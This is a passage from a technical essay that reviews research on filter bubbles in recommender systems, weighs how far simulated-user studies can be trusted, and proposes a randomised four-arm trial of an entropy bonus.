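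Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that declining diversity is inevitable. The proof uses a simplified model in which temperature appears only in terms multiplied by leniency, the users' tendency to approve of any item, and then sets leniency to zero. If each item belongs to one category, the only remaining effect is a drift towards the categories with the most items, at the same speed whatever the temperature. The decline comes from how the users behave, so the proof is weak evidence about what a recommender could achieve with people who behave differently.

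One of their remedies resembles an adaptive entropy bonus because it gives more randomness to users with narrower interests. On Ciao, it raised category entropy by 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. On Epinions, entropy rose by 6.7% and accuracy fell by 3.7%. Reranking for diversity did better on both sites. Entropy rose by 15.5% on Ciao while accuracy fell by 0.6%, and on Epinions entropy rose by 7.4% and accuracy by 3.3%. These are averages over 1,000 rounds, so they show that diversity was higher overall but not whether it declined more slowly.

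Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, report that mildly random recommendations did little to relieve filter bubbles. Whether this is evidence against an entropy bonus depends on how they measured the bubbles. They simulated the same 200 users twice over eight rounds, once with instructions to explore unfamiliar items and once with instructions to rely on the recommender. They then divided the number of categories shown to the explorers by the number shown to the passive users. A ratio near 1 counts as a severe bubble, because exploring barely increases the number of categories a user is shown.

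The ratio helps separate confinement from taste, but the way it is calculated almost guarantees that randomness lowers it. If explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 8, the ratio is 1.5. If random items then add four new categories to everyone's lists, the ratio drops to 1.33 and the bubble appears to have worsened, although everyone sees more categories. A completely random recommender should score about 1 because it ignores what users do. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that randomness leaves exposure narrow than that it fails to make a recommender more responsive.

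### Methods aimed at filter bubbles

Some researchers have trained recommenders to avoid filter bubbles without relying on policy entropy. In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat a filter bubble as overexposure to similar items in a short time. They began by analysing a week of data from 7,176 users of the video platform Kuaishou, covering 34 million views. The more videos with the same tag a person had watched in the past hour, the less of the next such video they watched and the less time they spent in its comments.

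CIRS accounts for overexposure in its reward. It predicts a user's satisfaction as y/(1 + e), where y is their interest in the item and e is an overexposure score that grows with the number of similar items they have recently seen. If Ana's interest in *Arrival* is 0.9 and a run of similar films has raised e to 0.5, her predicted satisfaction is 0.6. A policy trained on this reward learns to space out similar items.

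The main test used a dataset in which nearly every user had watched nearly every video, so the simulator could look up a real response to almost any recommendation. Gao and colleagues made simulated users quit when recent recommendations were too similar. CIRS earned more total satisfaction than any competing method. Recommenders that were trained once and then randomised, either by sampling or by occasionally picking a random item, still lost users early. A method that favours items with uncertain predictions had the shortest sessions of all.

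A reinforcement-learning policy without the overexposure term also learned to keep users watching until the 100-video limit, so in that test the term raised satisfaction but not session length. CIRS also lost its advantage when the simulated users became very easily bored. Because each user's tastes were fixed and a session lasted at most 100 videos, the experiment tests repetition within a session, not whether a person's exposure narrows over months.

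In *Breaking Filter Bubble* (2023), Li, Dong and colleagues drew a graph linking users to the items they had interacted with, and looked for communities, clusters with many links inside and few to the rest of the graph. Their method uses reinforcement learning to pick a few extra recommendations that connect these communities. They report that, in simulations with a feedback loop, isolated communities became fewer or smaller, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

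A separate community isn't necessarily a filter bubble, though. The two datasets come from Gowalla, an app on which people recorded the places they visited, and from Yelp reviews. People in different cities visit different restaurants, so those links would form clusters even without a recommender. The relevant result is the difference between the simulations with and without the extra recommendations.

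In the more recent *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use a language model to choose categories and a reinforcement-learning policy to choose items within them. They instruct the language model to avoid categories the user has seen too often. They report higher long-term satisfaction in a simulator, but, as with CIRS, this doesn't measure how a user's exposure changed.

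### How far to trust simulated users

The results of each of these simulations depend partly on how its users were designed to behave. RecLoop's users had to choose one of the five products on offer in every cycle and couldn't search, leave or buy anything else, so every new purchase in the training data came from the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues' users sometimes chose for themselves, but 80% of the options they considered were popular items or items from their own past, so some of the narrowing in those runs may come from the users' own habits. Tang and colleagues' users grew fonder of whatever they had approved of, which favours narrowing. CIRS's users left when they got bored, which favours variety.

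How simulated users are set up can matter as much as the recommender does. Feng and colleagues told the simulated users of one recommender to explore, and the variety in their lists declined more slowly than it did for ordinary simulated users of another recommender. The instructions made more difference than the choice between the two systems.

Simulating users with a language model makes individual choices more realistic, but it doesn't show how people change over months. Feng and colleagues checked their simulated users against real people's choices and ratings. That check is useful, but a simulator can correctly predict which film someone picks tonight and still be wrong about their choices over the next three months. Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour. They also ran each set-up only once, with users that always gave the same answer to the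 same prompt, so the amount of narrowing in RecLoop isn't an estimate of how much would happen in a real shop.

Simulations are more dependable for comparing recommenders that face the same users. A result deserves more confidence if it holds for different kinds of simulated users, such as people whose tastes shift toward what they are shown and people who get bored. A service that has run live experiments can also simulate one of them and check whether the result matches the live one. For Google's experiment, a credible simulator would have to show an entropy bonus raising variety without a significant gain in enjoyment. A simulator that fails this check is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a new bonus.

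### Evidence from real people

Researchers disagree about how strong filter bubbles are in practice, partly because some measure exposure, some consumption and some opinion. A change in one doesn't imply a change in the others. For example, adding westerns to a user's list broadens her exposure, but not her consumption if she ignores them.

In a 2023 review of 34 papers, Areeb and colleagues conclude "confidently" that filter bubbles exist in recommenders. Their main table lists four papers that tested for a filter bubble and found one, two that found none, and 27 that assumed one existed, though the review's text gives somewhat different counts. The selection rules also favoured papers that proposed a remedy, and people who develop remedies usually believe the problem exists. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

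The two studies with contrary findings are also inconclusive. One found that after customers of an online music service followed recommendations, their purchases became more similar to one another's. That is evidence against fragmentation, but each customer's range could have shrunk at the same time. The other study measured how surprising and satisfying users found their recommendations, but not how varied the recommendations were.

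Measuring a recommender's effect on reading diversity over time requires a comparison group, because diversity can fall even without a personalised recommender. Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, followed 1,037 people who had joined the online service of the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei in May 2017. The service had no personalised recommender at the time. The researchers grouped articles by shared readership and computed the entropy of each person's reading across the groups. Average entropy fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July, a statistically significant drop, although it rose for 355 of the readers.

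These subscribers were new and may have looked around at first, then settled on what they liked. If they also read fewer articles in July, that alone could have lowered the measured entropy. Whatever the reason, anyone who had introduced a recommender in June and compared reading before and after would probably have blamed the recommender for the decline.

Sonoda and colleagues also simulated 45 days of news reading. The entropy of readers' interests started at 3.63 and fell to 1.21 when the service recommended articles similar to those already read. It fell to 1.50 with no recommender, and only to 2.80 with collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar readers have read. Interests began as random numbers spread over all categories, so they could hardly become broader. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the falls. Interests narrowed less with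 collaborative filtering than with no recommender, so some recommenders may slow a narrowing that would happen anyway.

Some evidence from real users supports this. Sonoda and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the range of films recommended to users and the range they rated both shrank over time. The range shrank less for users who followed the recommendations, but they chose to do so and may have differed from the others to begin with.

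The evidence from Spotify points the other way. Barlacchi and colleagues cite two 2020 studies, by Anderson and colleagues and by Holtz and colleagues, as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of listening over time. Listening is a measure of consumption, so a fall in its diversity could come from narrower recommendations or from people accepting the most familiar part of a broad selection. These two causes would call for different remedies.

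YouTube audits come closer to measuring exposure because they record what the site recommends. In an audit by Hussein and colleagues, summarised in Gao and colleagues' CIRS paper, a user's age, gender and location didn't significantly increase the misinformation shown to new accounts, but did have an effect once an account had a history of watching misinformation. Ribeiro and colleagues, cited by Barlacchi and colleagues, found that chains of recommendations could lead to more extreme content. These audits show what is available to someone who behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way.

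Experiments on social feeds have mostly been about politics. Barlacchi and colleagues cite large experiments by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and work by Levy (2021) suggesting that algorithmic exposure can amplify polarisation. Results about attitudes are weak evidence of whether a film service keeps showing a viewer the same kind of film. A feed could become much narrower without a measurable effect on attitudes, and a service might still want to broaden it, if only because people get bored.

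### A trial of an entropy bonus

A trial could test directly whether filter bubbles shrink by running the feedback loop separately with and without an entropy bonus. It would need to assign users at random to four arms.

| Arm | Policy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Tuned without a bonus | Shows how much exposure narrows at present |
| Bonus | Tuned in the same way, with an entropy bonus | Shows whether the bonus changes that |
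| Temperature | Baseline policy, sampled at a higher temperature | Shows whether the bonus does more than simple sampling |
| Cut loop | Baseline policy, with the model and users' histories frozen on the first day | Shows how much exposure changes without feedback |

The temperature in the temperature arm should be set so that the arm's policy entropy matches that of the bonus arm at the start. It should then stay fixed, so that the two arms' entropies can diverge. This arm makes sense only for a service that samples its recommendations. A service that sorts items by score could use a reranking arm instead, set to give the same diversity as the bonus arm on the first day.

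The cut-loop arm provides the comparison that was missing at Nikkei. Exposure can narrow because the catalogue changes, and this arm measures how much. Its recommendations will get worse as its model goes out of date, so few users should be assigned to it. On a news service, a frozen model would soon have nothing current to recommend. The arm could instead retrain on responses from a separate group shown randomly chosen articles, while still ignoring its own users' clicks since the first day.

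In the other three arms, the recommender must be retrained only on data from its own users, to avoid the leakage between groups that Su and colleagues describe in ordinary A/B tests. The same applies to anything else derived from user behaviour, such as popularity counts or the model behind a collaborative-filtering reward. The semantic IDs should stay fixed throughout, because new codes could themselves change the code entropy. Each of these arms should also train on the same amount of data.

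When each arm is retrained separately, all its users share one model, so if that model happens to drift towards science fiction, all their recommendations do too. A million users then amount to something closer to one observation than to a million. The remedy is to divide each retrained arm into several groups, perhaps five, each with its own model and log, and to base the confidence intervals on the differences between groups. This means training several times as many models, but without it, chance drift could be mistaken for an effect of the bonus.

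The number of retraining rounds in a test matters as much as its length in weeks. In the two-topic model, the results for α = 0.4 and α = 0.6 were barely different after one round but clearly different after ten. RecLoop ran for 15 cycles, and a 16-week test with weekly retraining would allow about as many. A service that retrains daily would reach 15 cycles in just over two weeks, but people's habits may take longer to change, so its test should also last several months.

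A useful follow-up to the trial would be to give everyone the same model and policy for a month. If users from the baseline arm still see a narrower range, the histories they built up during the trial must be the cause. If the difference disappears at once, it came from the policy alone and lasted only while the policy was in use.

The main outcome should be the change in the diversity of what each user sees between the first four weeks and the last four. Category entropy is a suitable measure if it is calculated over everything a user saw in each period instead of averaged over single lists. Heavy users see more items and so tend to see more categories. Drawing the same number of items at random from each user's record in each period corrects for this.

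The other outcomes help to interpret the main one:

- **Entropy of the first code**, in case the lists keep their variety within fewer regions of the catalogue.
- **Overlap between users and coverage**, in case individual lists broaden because everyone gets the same wide selection.
- **Consumption**, measured in the same way as exposure, to see whether people take up the extra variety.
- **Accuracy, satisfaction and days of use**, to measure the cost.
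- **Responses to a few random recommendations**, perhaps one in a hundred in every arm, left out of the exposure figures. These show whether tastes have narrowed, because every arm is offering the same kind of choice.

Measuring users' opinions requires a separate survey, which is worth running only where a change in opinion would matter, as on a news service. Dropout can also bias the results. If the users with the narrowest lists get bored and leave the baseline arm, that arm will look more diverse than it was. The analysis should report how many people left each arm and check whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about what they would have seen had they stayed.

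**What would count against the bonus.** The team should decide in advance how much narrowing the bonus has to prevent to be worth its cost, for example at least a quarter of what the loop causes. Suppose the trial then gives these average entropies, in nats:

| Arm | First four weeks | Last four weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Bonus | 2.20 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| Cut loop | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

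The loop accounts for 0.30 nats of narrowing in the baseline, which is the baseline's fall in entropy minus the fall in the cut-loop arm. The bonus prevented 0.05 nats of that narrowing, or a sixth. Users in the bonus arm saw more variety throughout, and a comparison on the last day would favour the bonus by 0.25 nats. But if the confidence interval for the share prevented lies entirely below a quarter, the bonus has failed as a remedy for filter bubbles, though the service might still keep it for the extra variety.

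If the bonus arm narrows as fast as the temperature arm at the same accuracy, that would also count against the bonus, because the service could get the same benefit without retraining. If the baseline narrows no faster than the cut-loop arm, the trial has found no filter bubble, so it can't show whether the bonus would shrink one on a service that has one.
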